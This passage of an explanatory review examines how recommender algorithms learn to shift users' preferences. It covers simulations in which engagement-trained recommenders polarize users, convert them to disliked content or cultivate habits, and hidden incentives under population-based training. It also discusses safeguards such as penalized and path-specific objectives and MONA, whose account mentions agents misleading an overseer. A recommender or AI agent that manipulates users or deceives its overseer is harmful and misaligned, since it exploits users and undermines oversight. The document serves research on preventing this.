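| Trained on clicks on extreme posts | 59% | 18% |
| Trained on clicks on moderate posts | 51% | 23% |

The risk that users would quit barely restrained the polarizing recommender. It moved most users to the two extremes, yet the share who quit was only 3 percentage points higher than with the recommender trained on all clicks, a gap that could be due to chance. It typically began with posts that leaned slightly toward the user's side, then moved on to more extreme ones. The simulated users quit only after ignoring too many posts, never because they object to how they have changed, so someone who changes gradually and keeps clicking has no reason to leave.

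About half of the centrist users quit. To move them to an extreme, the polarizing recommender had to show them many posts that they ignored. It also had little incentive to keep them, since it got no reward for their clicks on moderate posts. A company that sells advertising next to every post would lose more when users quit.

The recommender trained on all clicks also had a long horizon, but it didn't drive users to the extremes. It stopped recommending far-left and far-right posts, and by the end no far-right users were left. Most users clustered around the two positions that had been most common at the start.

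### The same algorithm with two horizons

Neither of these studies varied the discount factor, but Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained recommenders with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 and kept the rest of the method the same. They also proposed a way to predict, before a company deploys a new recommender, how it would change people.

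Carroll and colleagues train a model to estimate each user's current preferences from a log of what the platform showed and what the user chose. They assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, so they can check the estimates against the user's next choice. To test a new recommender, they have it pick a feed for a simulated user. They then draw the user's choice from the model, add the feed and the choice to the history, and repeat. They average many runs to forecast how preferences would develop.

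The forecast alone doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore define "safe shifts", which are ways preferences could develop that they are willing to trust. In one, the user's initial preferences stay the same. In the other, they change as they would if the user saw a random feed, which stands in for how people develop without a recommender. They then ask how much the items a user chose would have been worth to that user under each safe shift. If the user values the items highly after the change but would have valued them little under either safe shift, the recommender has probably shifted the user's preferences in an unusual direction.

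The amended objective sums, with equal weight, the value of the chosen items under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those a random feed would have produced. Carroll and colleagues call this penalized training because a recommender scores lower when it changes users in ways they wouldn't value under the two safe sets of preferences, the initial and random-feed ones.

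In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite direction. Users' tastes start near 130°. Users whose tastes are near 270° more consistently choose the items they like best, so a recommender gets more engagement from them. A random feed makes most users' tastes drift away from 270°, toward 80°.

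| Training | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, γ = 0 | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Engagement only, γ = 0.99 | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Amended objective, γ = 0 | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Amended objective, γ = 0.99 | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

When the objective was engagement alone, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31% but lowered the combined score by 35%. The recommender had concentrated users' tastes in one region, far from where they began. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user whose tastes have moved there, but the same item is worth −0.77 under that user's initial tastes and −0.98 under tastes at 80°. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

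With the amended objective, the longer horizon raised the combined score by 24%. Planning ahead made the recommender better at whatever its objective rewarded, which increased both the harm under the engagement objective and the benefit under the amended one. The benefit is close to automatic, because the amended recommender maximizes the same combined score that Carroll and colleagues use to judge it. The harm is more informative, because the engagement objective didn't include the other two scores.

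Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. That is lower than the ordinary myopic recommender's 5.71, so a company paid by engagement would have a reason to keep the system it has. Which shifts count as safe is also debatable. A random feed influences people too, and someone who discovers a love of woodworking through good recommendations could count as having shifted unsafely. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders.

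The figures in the table assume perfect knowledge of how users change. Carroll and colleagues repeated the exercise with a model learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. Penalized training still worked, with a true combined score of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for engagement alone. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the score for engagement alone at 7.17, more than twice the true value. A company that used such a model to decide whether a single recommender was safe enough could approve one that it should reject.

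### A myopic learner inside a longer loop

Setting γ to 0 removes the long horizon, but it does not always stop a system from learning to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users.

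In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a learner plays a game in which its reward depends on its current and previous moves. At each step it can invest or take, which they call "cooperate" and "defect" after the prisoner's dilemma. Investing lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1.

| Previous move | Reward for taking now | Reward for investing now |
|---|---|---|
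| Took | −0.5 | −1 |
| Invested | 0.5 | 0 |

Investing represents giving up some reward now to change the user and earn more later. It is worthwhile when γ is above 0.5. A learner with γ = 0 should always take, because taking earns 0.5 more at the current step whatever happened before. Ordinary myopic learners took almost every time.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common technique that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still had γ = 0, but many populations came to invest most of the time, especially large ones with short intervals between replacements. A learner that always invests earns 0 per step and one that always takes earns −0.5, so selecting learners by their results favors investing even if no individual learner weighs the future.

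The problem can appear even without the outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a plain Q-learner with γ = 0 settled on investing. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly received the reward for investing after investing (0) or for taking after taking (−0.5), which made investing look better. This happened only with a particular starting point, and with others the learner always took.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten user types and ten article types. Showing an article type increases a user's interest in it, and users who like what they see visit more often. The recommender is trained only to predict which article the user will click. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training had changed their users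 more than equally accurate ones without it.

They tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner invested, another would get the benefit. Rotation largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender, where the copies had diverged and needed different recommendations.

Companies also run an outer loop when they tune a myopic ranker for long-term retention. If a team tests several versions on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the most visits a month later, it selects for whatever raised visits, including changes to the users. Because each group stays with one version, any visits gained by changing users count toward the version that changed them. The selection is weaker than in population-based training because a team compares far fewer versions.

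### Users designed to be changed

The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers designed the simulated users so that changing them would increase the recommender's reward. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift in their news recommender occurs "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users. An algorithm that maximizes reward will exploit any such incentive, so the results can't show that changing real users would also increase reward.

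Two of the simulations show how much depends on this choice. Kasirzadeh and Evans' polarized users click on up to 75% of posts from their own side, so polarizing users brings more clicks. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on how far a post is from the user's position, and extreme users are no more likely than moderate ones to click on a post at the same distance. Polarizing users therefore brings no extra clicks on well-matched posts, and the recommender trained on all clicks didn't polarize them. Both recommenders optimized for clicks over long horizons. The difference between them matches the condition in Carroll and colleagues' later theorem, which applies only if the changed user provides more reward.

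The researchers can reasonably reply that they were testing whether an ordinary algorithm would find such an opportunity without being told to look for it, not whether people are like this. But the experiments made the search easy. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy given enough training, and their simulation has only about 1.9 million possible states. Carroll and colleagues let their recommender choose from six kinds of feed and, to speed up training, gave it precise estimates of each user's preferences.

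Sparr's polarizing recommender had a harder task. Its neural network received only the last 100 posts and clicks, but it still learned to move users gradually toward the extremes. It needed a million training sessions and a direct reward for extreme clicks. A large platform has that many users, but their behavior is much noisier and the reward for changing them may come much later. None of the four studies tests whether an algorithm can find a strategy under those conditions.

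### Simulations since 2024

Later studies use more general mathematics or more realistic users, but rarely both. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares a recommender that matches users' present opinions with one that plans ahead. Both show everyone the same item, as a television channel does, and both are designed to keep it close to what people already think.

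In an invented case with two users, opinions range from 0 to 1. One user is fixed at 1. The other starts at 0 and settles at 80% of whatever position the recommender shows. The matching recommender always shows the average opinion, which settles at 0.83 and leaves the second user at 0.67. The planner accounts for the fact that only the second user can move, so it shows 0.96 and brings that user to 0.77. Planning reduces the mismatch between the position shown and the users' opinions by about 30%. It also changes the persuadable user more, although matching alone moves that user most of the way. Sprenger and colleagues' planner has an exact model of how opinions spread, which they say is impossible in practice.

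In several other models, recommenders also influence users without planning ahead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) finds that a recommender that assumes tastes never change has unintended effects on users whose tastes do. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), recommending content that matches users' current opinions reinforces those opinions, and occasionally showing something different weakens the effect.

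Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, keep the horizon infinite and vary the weights in an objective that rewards engagement and penalizes, among other things, polarization and drift from the opinions people would have held without the recommender. They derive a condition on the weights that guarantees the problem is well-behaved. For one user and one topic, with the four relevant penalty weights set to 1, the condition holds as long as the engagement weight is below about 2.9. Above that level the guarantee no longer applies, and in some of their examples opinions grow without limit or no best policy exists. This agrees with Carroll and colleagues' result that the effect of a long horizon depends on the objective being optimized, but Mariano and Frasca don't fit their model to data.

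Users may also defend themselves. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated users who kept clicking by a fixed rule drifted furthest from their original opinions, while those who steadily clicked less returned to their original views. This defense only works for people who notice that their opinions are drifting and don't want them to.

Language models can also make simulated users more lifelike. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 such users only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and tended to rate very different genres lower. Repeated exposure has a similar effect on people. However, the model may be reproducing descriptions of that effect from its training data, or continuing the pattern in its recent history, so this is weak evidence about how human tastes change.

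Engineers also use simulated users to train and compare recommenders, usually measuring success by engagement. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a one-step recommender with one trained on rewards from the whole session, across 100,000 simulated sessions. With the longer horizon, simulated users watched 9.1% more videos for at least ten seconds. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a learned user model that responds to changes in a user's history, such as a five-star rating changed to one star. It compares recommenders by total reward over ten turns. Gains like these need not come from better recommendations, as the 31% rise in engagement in Carroll and colleagues' simulation shows.

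## Is any horizon safe, or must the objective change?

A longer horizon stops clickbait in one model but makes converting Bob worthwhile in another. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these results by identifying three effects of a longer horizon on a system that could influence its users.

A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence. A system that plans four steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten, whether that strategy teaches someone a difficult concept or manipulates their preferences.

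It also gives influence time to repay its cost, which is why Carroll and colleagues' theorem requires a long enough horizon.

Finally, a longer horizon reveals the later harms of influence, as long as those harms lower the reward, and this is the effect that removes clickbait.

A single kind of influence can show all three effects. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 per step. Influencing the user earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. With a one-step horizon, the system can't change the user at all. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but influence earns less in total than leaving the user alone. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. From 16 steps onward, the falling rewards make its total lower again. In another example, which they admit is contrived, influence is optimal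 at every odd horizon and at no even one. So neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon makes a system safer in general.

### A middle range between clickbait and habit

A platform can influence people in several ways at once, and a horizon that removes one may encourage another. In a hypothetical example from Carroll and colleagues, lengthening a recommender's horizon stops it from using clickbait but gives it an incentive to make users addicted.

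We can see when this happens by adding a third strategy, habit cultivation, to the earlier example of clickbait and quality. In that example, quality earned 1 unit of engagement per period, while clickbait earned 2 in the first period and 0.5 in each later one. With habit cultivation, the platform concentrates for three periods on getting the user to open the app at fixed times, which earns only 0.2 per period. After that, the user opens it automatically, and the platform earns 1.6 per period. If we assume quality is best for the user, a horizon is safe when quality earns the most over it.

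Multiplying the discounted total for habit by (1−γ), as before, gives

0.2(1 − γ³) + 1.6γ³ = 0.2 + 1.4γ³

| Discount factor γ | Clickbait | Quality | Habit | Best for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.38 | Clickbait |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.79 | Quality |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.22 | Habit |

Clickbait wins when γ is below about 0.67, quality wins between 0.67 and 0.83, and habit wins above 0.83. The safe range corresponds to effective horizons of three to about six periods.

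If cultivation takes only one period, the total for habit becomes 0.2 + 1.4γ. Habit then beats quality at any γ above 0.57, and clickbait still beats quality at any γ below 0.67, so quality never has the highest total.

In general, suppose clickbait gains G once and loses L in every later period, compared with quality. Suppose cultivation loses C in each of n periods and gains B in every period after that. Quality is best for the platform when

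G/(G+L) < γ < (C/(C+B))^(1/n)

The safe range is wide if users punish clickbait quickly and habits take a long time to form. It disappears if the number on the left is larger than the one on the right. For instance, if the platform loses only 0.1 per later period from clickbait instead of 0.5, the number on the left rises to 0.91. The platform's best strategy then switches directly from clickbait to habit at a γ of about 0.85.

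A single γ also has to work for users who form habits at different speeds. At γ = 0.75, the platform would give quality to users whose habits take three periods to form, but it would cultivate habits in users who form them in one period.

Nobody has published these numbers for a real platform. The YouTube figures suggested that a recommender would need an effective horizon of about two months to avoid tabloid videos. The Chinese bedtime campaign raised late-night use in its first week, and use was still higher in the eighth. If the increase reflected a habit, the platform gave up no use to create it, and a system rewarded for use would at any horizon favor creating it over leaving people alone. The campaign may have worked in another way, but it doesn't support the hope that habits form too slowly to matter.

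Habits are not always bad for users either. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on work at Spotify, starts from the hypothesis that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by helping people form "item-level listening habits", such as returning to a particular podcast. One model predicts whether a user will briefly try an item, and another predicts how strong the resulting habit will be. This resembles the third strategy in the example, but the aim is to benefit the listener.

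### Myopic recommenders influence people too

Setting γ to 0 would rule out slow cultivation, but it would leave clickbait, whose reward arrives in a single step. It also might not make the system myopic in practice. Many companies rank items one at a time by a predicted longer-term outcome and retrain the predictor on new data. Carroll and colleagues show that this procedure can converge to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

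A hypothetical app ranks each video by the engagement it predicts over the rest of a five-video session. Ordinary videos get 1 unit of engagement each. The first episode of an unfamiliar series gets only 0.2, but each later episode gets 1.6 from people who have seen the first. At first, when a session opens with the series, each of the four remaining videos has only a 10% chance of being another episode. Such a session therefore gets about 0.2 + 4 × (0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 1) = 4.4, compared with 5 for an ordinary session, so the app avoids opening with the series.

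However, people who have seen the first episode also respond well to the next, so the retrained app gives them more episodes. Engagement in their sessions is now 0.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 6.6. As long as a few users still see the first episode by chance, the next round of retraining includes these higher totals, and the app starts opening sessions with the series. It now gives up engagement on the first video to get more later, although it has always picked the item with the highest predicted score.

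Reinforcement learning researchers call this procedure policy iteration. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender may be the longest horizon in any metric it predicts. Their example is YouTube's ranking by session watch time, described in 2016. The predictions of later saves that Wang and colleagues added at Pinterest could likewise extend the horizon as far as the end of a session. The result requires accurate predictions, but real platforms have noisy data, changing users and extra rules for filtering and variety. Nobody has measured how much these weaken the effect.

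Retraining can also change behavior when the metric is short-term and users' tastes stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on behavior that their own recommendations had influenced. They measured the similarity of two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

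When the recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would produce. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation made their choices more alike than ideal recommendations would, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got the least utility compared with ideal recommendations tended to have the most homogenized choices. Because the simulation holds preferences fixed, it shows that a feed can narrow what people do without shifting their preferences, and that a company could mistake the narrower behavior for their real tastes.

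*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interests change. The user has an interest score for each of 100 items and clicks on an item 50% of the time at a score of 0, 73% at 1 and 99% at 5. For many items, a click raises the score by up to 0.01 and an ignored recommendation lowers it by the same amount. One recommender has access to the user's exact current scores and shows the five highest-scoring items at each step. Over 5,000 steps, both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests narrowed to five items. Random recommendations changed interests much more slowly.

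A different recommender, which always picked the items with the strongest reinforcement, changed interests fastest. This shows that favoring reinforcing items speeds up change, but it isn't direct evidence against long horizons, because the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Jiang and colleagues describe this recommender as maximizing long-term engagement, but its choices don't depend on whether the user already likes an item. Someone with a score of −0.8 clicks only 31% of the time, so showing the item tends to lower their interest further, and interest in some items did fall in the results. A recommender that maximized long-run clicks would avoid those items.

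Adding five new items to the pool at each step stopped recommenders that deliberately tried unfamiliar items from driving interests to extremes. The two recommenders that always chose the top items, ranked by current interest or by reinforcement, still did so. These results depend on the assumption that people come to like something more when they are shown more of what they already like. But people also get tired of things, as in Saig and Rosenfeld's model of breaks, and a myopic recommender could then wear out an interest instead of inflating it.

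### Giving no credit for changing the user

If no horizon is reliably safe, designers can change what the system gets credit for. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) focus on parts of the environment they call *delicate*, where the proper value is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want an engineer to specify which beliefs a feed should reward. The method lets the system respond to users' beliefs but gives it no credit for changing them.

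To score a possible recommendation, the designers

1. choose a default, such as a simple recommender they trust, and simulate how the user's preferences would develop under it;
2. simulate everything else that would follow from the recommendation;
3. add up the rewards as if the user had the preferences from step 1.

The score of recommendation a is therefore the expected value of

U(a, Z_d)

where U is the total reward, d is the default, and Z_d stands for the preferences the user would have had under d. Because Z_d doesn't depend on a, no path leads from the recommendation through preferences to the reward. By the path test for causal diagrams, the system has no instrumental control incentive on preferences.

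In the earlier example, polarized users clicked on 60% of political posts, while users whose opinions hadn't changed clicked on 30% of political posts and 40% of apolitical ones. With an apolitical feed as the default, political posts now score 30% and apolitical posts score 40%, so the system shows apolitical posts.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a small artificial world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1, and the short way gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score for the short way assumes that the person is still on the path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short way. Similarly, a recommender with this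 objective would still follow changes in taste that had already happened.

They then tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating interests as delicate and loyalty to the platform as something the system could legitimately build. They used three kinds of default:

- Interests stay as they were at the start.
- Interests follow a simple rule for how they normally develop.
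- Interests develop as they would under random recommendations.

All three defaults slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the random-recommendation default did slightly better than the other two. The first default is the frozen preference model that Kasirzadeh and Evans thought came closest to working for recommenders.

Interests still drifted, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues' method is safe only in environments they call *stable*, where side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. If users with unchanged opinions clicked on 45% of political posts, the system would have a legitimate reason to choose those posts and would still polarize people. It would have no instrumental control incentive, but its objective would still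 create an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense.

The method is also hard to use outside a simulation. Designers can run an experiment to see how people react to a feed, but they can't give someone one feed together with the preferences that person would have developed under another. So beyond a single step, they need a simulator or strong assumptions. They also have to measure preferences and decide which parts of a person a company may deliberately influence.

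### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar later led work at Google DeepMind on a different way to separate long-term thinking from long-term rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an AI agent to maximize only its score for the current step. The score includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The agent can then learn long-term strategies, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The paper proves that, when choosing an action, such an agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them.

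For a feed, this might mean asking editors or a panel of users whether a recommendation is likely to be good for someone over the next month. A prediction trained on whether users came back would not qualify, because the score would again depend on outcomes. In the DeepMind experiments, strategies that exploited flaws in the reward over several steps could reappear when approval depended on outcomes.

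The method doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. An agent can still gain by telling people what they want to hear, or by misleading the overseer about an action. The method may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. For a recommender, human judgments about next month may also be much less accurate than predictions from billions of visits.

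### Eight ways to score a changing user

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts, and find a failure in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | It favors converting Bob, because the converted Bob gives high scores |
| Final reward | The user at the end | It favors converting Bob even in a single step, because his original objection doesn't count |
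| Initial reward | The user at the start | It locks in whatever the user wanted at first |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user as they would have developed if the system did nothing | It gives up on helping people develop in better ways, and can still favor clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how the user develops | It rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
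| Myopic reward | The user now, for one step only | It favors clickbait for users who still trust the platform |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen by the designers | It depends on that choice, and can still push the user away from the chosen version |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the user, each with a veto | It often permits only inaction |

Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences protects Bob from manipulation if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he ever changes his mind. Asking for his preferences again every year might not help, because the system's influence would keep his answers the same.

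Initial preferences can even favor changing the person who holds them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he then comes to hate it. By his original standards, the assistant should keep encouraging him forever, even though his evaluation at each moment would then be −10.

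The natural-shifts objective fails in a less obvious way in the clickbait model. If inaction means showing news, a user whom the system leaves alone never becomes disillusioned, and so would respond more strongly to clickbait than to news. The objective scores recommendations by this hypothetical user's response rather than the real user's, so a system optimizing it recommends clickbait at every step, long after the real user has lost trust in the platform.

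Combining objectives helps in some cases. Penalized training, which Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022, adds up the scores from a user's current, initial and undisturbed preferences, which are three rows of the table. The original Bob scores exposure at −100 and inaction at 10, while the converted Bob scores exposure at 100 and inaction at −100. If Bob starts in his original state, each exposure after the first earns 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 and constant inaction earns 30 per step, so the combined objective favors never exposing him. If he starts out converted, each exposure after the first earns 100 + 100 − 100 = 100. Doing nothing lets him return to his original state and then earns 10 − 100 + 10 = −80 per step, so the combined objective favors continued exposure, which keeps him converted.

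ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, avoids choosing between versions of the user. A policy qualifies only if every version the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another.

This veto protects Bob and stops the assistant from pushing Derek into poetry, but it also rules out nudging Diana to exercise, because Diana objects when she is tired. In four of the paper's five worked examples, ParetoUD chooses the action that counts as inaction. In the fifth, Charlie wants to drink more water than he does, and an AI system can motivate him only by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD recommends making him anxious, and Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether that is acceptable. Requiring unanimous approval can therefore block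 influence that many people would welcome and still permit influence that many would question.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be cautious, which often means doing nothing, or make contestable judgments about which influence is good. Their examples are tiny and use invented scores, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it usually does. A company might find that one of the eight objectives works well for most of its users, but it would still need a way to recognize the users for whom it doesn't.

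### Limits on how people may change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that ParetoUD is too conservative to be useful. They consider influence on preferences unavoidable and often good, as in education, so they think designers should regulate how it happens. They propose that a system maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change the person.

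One of these limits concerns conflict within a person. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. Write Dₜ for how strongly these layers disagree about what to do at time t. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ γᵗDₜ ≤ ε

where ε is the total conflict that the designers will tolerate. Suppose Ben wants to keep watching videos at midnight but also wants to be rested for his children, and each such night counts as a disagreement of 1. With γ = 1 and ε = 5 for a month, a policy that leaves Ben torn in this way on more than five nights is unacceptable. Here γ weights future conflict instead of future engagement, so a high value makes the limit stricter.

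A system could also meet this limit by persuading Ben that sleep doesn't matter, since his wants and values would then agree. Another limit requires that people, looking back from their final state, endorse what happened to them. The converted Bob would gladly do so, so this limit has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and safeguards that keep people's beliefs accurate, and these would be needed to exclude cases like Bob's. They offer the mathematics as a starting point, and it leaves open how a platform that sees only people's behavior would measure conflict between their wants and values.

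*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a population rather than one person. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of social connections and differences between people. These interactions matter for feeds because a policy that tracks each user's preferences well may still affect how norms spread between users.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which changes in people's moral judgments a system should follow. The system should follow later judgments if they reflect better-formed preferences, but earlier judgments may be the better guide if people have merely stopped weighing all the information in front of them. Designers of a feed would face the same problem with users like Ana and Ben, whose visits can look alike even though their reasons for visiting differ.

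## When does a firm profit from forming habits?

A company can plan years ahead even if its recommender optimizes only one step ahead. A company that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a daily discount factor γ of about 0.9997, which gives an effective horizon of more than ten years. The company also controls more than the ranking, including whether the next video plays automatically, when notifications go out and how many ads appear. Even if engineers shortened the recommender's horizon or rewrote its objective, the company might still profit from using these other features to form habits.

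### Past use as a stock

Economists often model a habit as a *habit stock*, an accumulation of past use that raises the desire for present use. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, write the change in this stock over time as

dS/dt = c − δS

where S is the stock, c is current use and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. (Their full equation also subtracts whatever people do to get rid of a habit faster.) Someone who watches videos for two hours a day, with a δ of 0.1 per day, ends up with a stock of 20 hours. After a week without videos, about half of it is left.

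A person's enjoyment at any moment depends on both c and S. Becker and Murphy assume that people plan ahead to get the most enjoyment over their lives, discounting the future at a rate σ. Such a person considers the "full price" of use, which is any money it costs now plus the later harm or benefit of a larger stock. A person is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. In a simplified version of the model, this happens when

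(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS

Here α_cS measures how much a larger stock increases the appeal of further use, and −α_SS measures how quickly the effect of adding to the stock worsens as the stock grows. People who discount the future heavily meet the condition more easily, because later harm adds less to their full price. Becker and Murphy's examples include jogging and religion as well as cigarettes, so an addiction in their sense can be good for a person.

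### Paying people to use their phones less

If using social media builds a habit stock, people who cut down for a few weeks should use it less for some time afterwards. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. Participants installed an app on their Android phones that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps.

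A random quarter of participants learned that they would get a bonus for reducing their use during a three-week period that began three weeks later. The bonus was $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, or $2.50 per hour of use given up. The table compares them with participants who were not offered the bonus.

| Three-week period | Difference in daily use |
|---|---|
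| Between the announcement and the payments | −5 minutes |
| During the payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| First period after the payments | −19 minutes |
| Second period after the payments | −12 minutes |

Allcott and colleagues assigned the bonus at random and recorded use automatically, so their result is strong evidence that cutting down has lasting effects. It is less clear that the cause is a habit in the everyday sense. They point out that people who spend less time online may also let connections with friends lapse, or forget what they had learned about using the apps.

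Allcott and colleagues describe the results with a stock that changes once every three weeks. In slightly different notation,

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

xₜ = k + hsₜ

where x is daily use, k is what use would be without a habit, h is how strongly the stock raises use, and ρ is the share of the stock and of new use that carries over. They estimate ρ at about 0.30 and h at about 1.15. One extra minute a day in one period then leads to 0.34 extra minutes in the next and 0.22 in the one after. These numbers reproduce the decline from 56 to 19 to 12 minutes, but they had to, since Allcott and colleagues chose them to fit it.

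If ρ(1 + h) were above 1, each increase in use would lead to a larger one. Becker and Murphy think that strong addictions are unstable in a similar way, so people either use more and more or quit abruptly. The estimated value is 0.64, so the average participant's habit fades.

### What a patient firm would give up

Becker and Murphy model only the user, but we can use the same kind of equations to work out what a habit is worth to a company that sells attention. With Allcott and colleagues' estimates, each extra minute of use now leads to a total of

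hρ/(1 − ρ(1 + h)) ≈ 0.96

extra minutes in later periods. A company that counts only the current three weeks values an extra minute at one minute's advertising revenue. A very patient company values it at almost two.

Suppose a company earns 1 cent per minute from someone who watches for 100 minutes a day. For three weeks it shows fewer ads, which lowers its revenue to 0.8 cents per minute but raises viewing to 115 minutes a day. Its daily revenue falls from 100 cents to 92. Then it restores the ads. The 15 extra minutes lead to about 14 more over the later periods, worth 14 cents, which is more than the 8 cents it gave up. This is profitable if the company's γ per three-week period is above about 0.78, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about three months.

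Because the habit fades, even the most patient company would accept a loss today of at most 0.96 minutes' revenue for each extra minute of use. Carroll and colleagues' theorem has no such limit because it assumes the change in the user is permanent.

The same calculation applies whether an extra minute of use comes from a better video or from a notification at seven in the morning. A more patient company therefore has more reason both to improve its product and to pester people. An impatient company can also form habits, since anything that raises use today adds to the stock of habit as a side effect.

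### Do users see the habit coming?

Suppose watching an hour of videos tonight builds a habit that will later make the viewer lose sleep they value at $3. A viewer who takes that loss into account watches only if the hour is worth more than $3 to them, so the company has to offer videos that good. A viewer who ignores the loss watches if the hour is worth anything at all, so the company can profit from a habit that leaves the viewer worse off.

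If everyone considered a habit's future harm to themselves as well as its price, governments would have no reason to protect people from their own habits. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* explains that the best regulation in Becker and Murphy's model depends only on the harm that users do to others. The paper also tests whether smokers look ahead, using tax increases that US states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Smokers cut down before the increases took effect, which suggests that they do look ahead. But a smoker can look ahead and still give in to temptation, so foresight alone doesn't show that the habit is good for them.

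Allcott and colleagues ran a similar test by announcing their payments early. Participants who considered the habit should have started cutting down before the payments began, to make the paid reduction easier. In the second half of the waiting period, they used the apps only about 2 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which is 12% of the roughly 16 minutes the model predicts for people with full foresight. Yet in surveys, participants predicted the lasting effects of the payments fairly accurately. They seem to have known that the apps were habit-forming but given this little weight in their daily choices. If so, many users would already know what a warning about habits would say.

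Companies can also profit from customers who misjudge their own self-control. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self Control*, predict that profit-maximizing firms will charge such customers more than cost for each use of leisure goods, which are enjoyable now but have drawbacks later.

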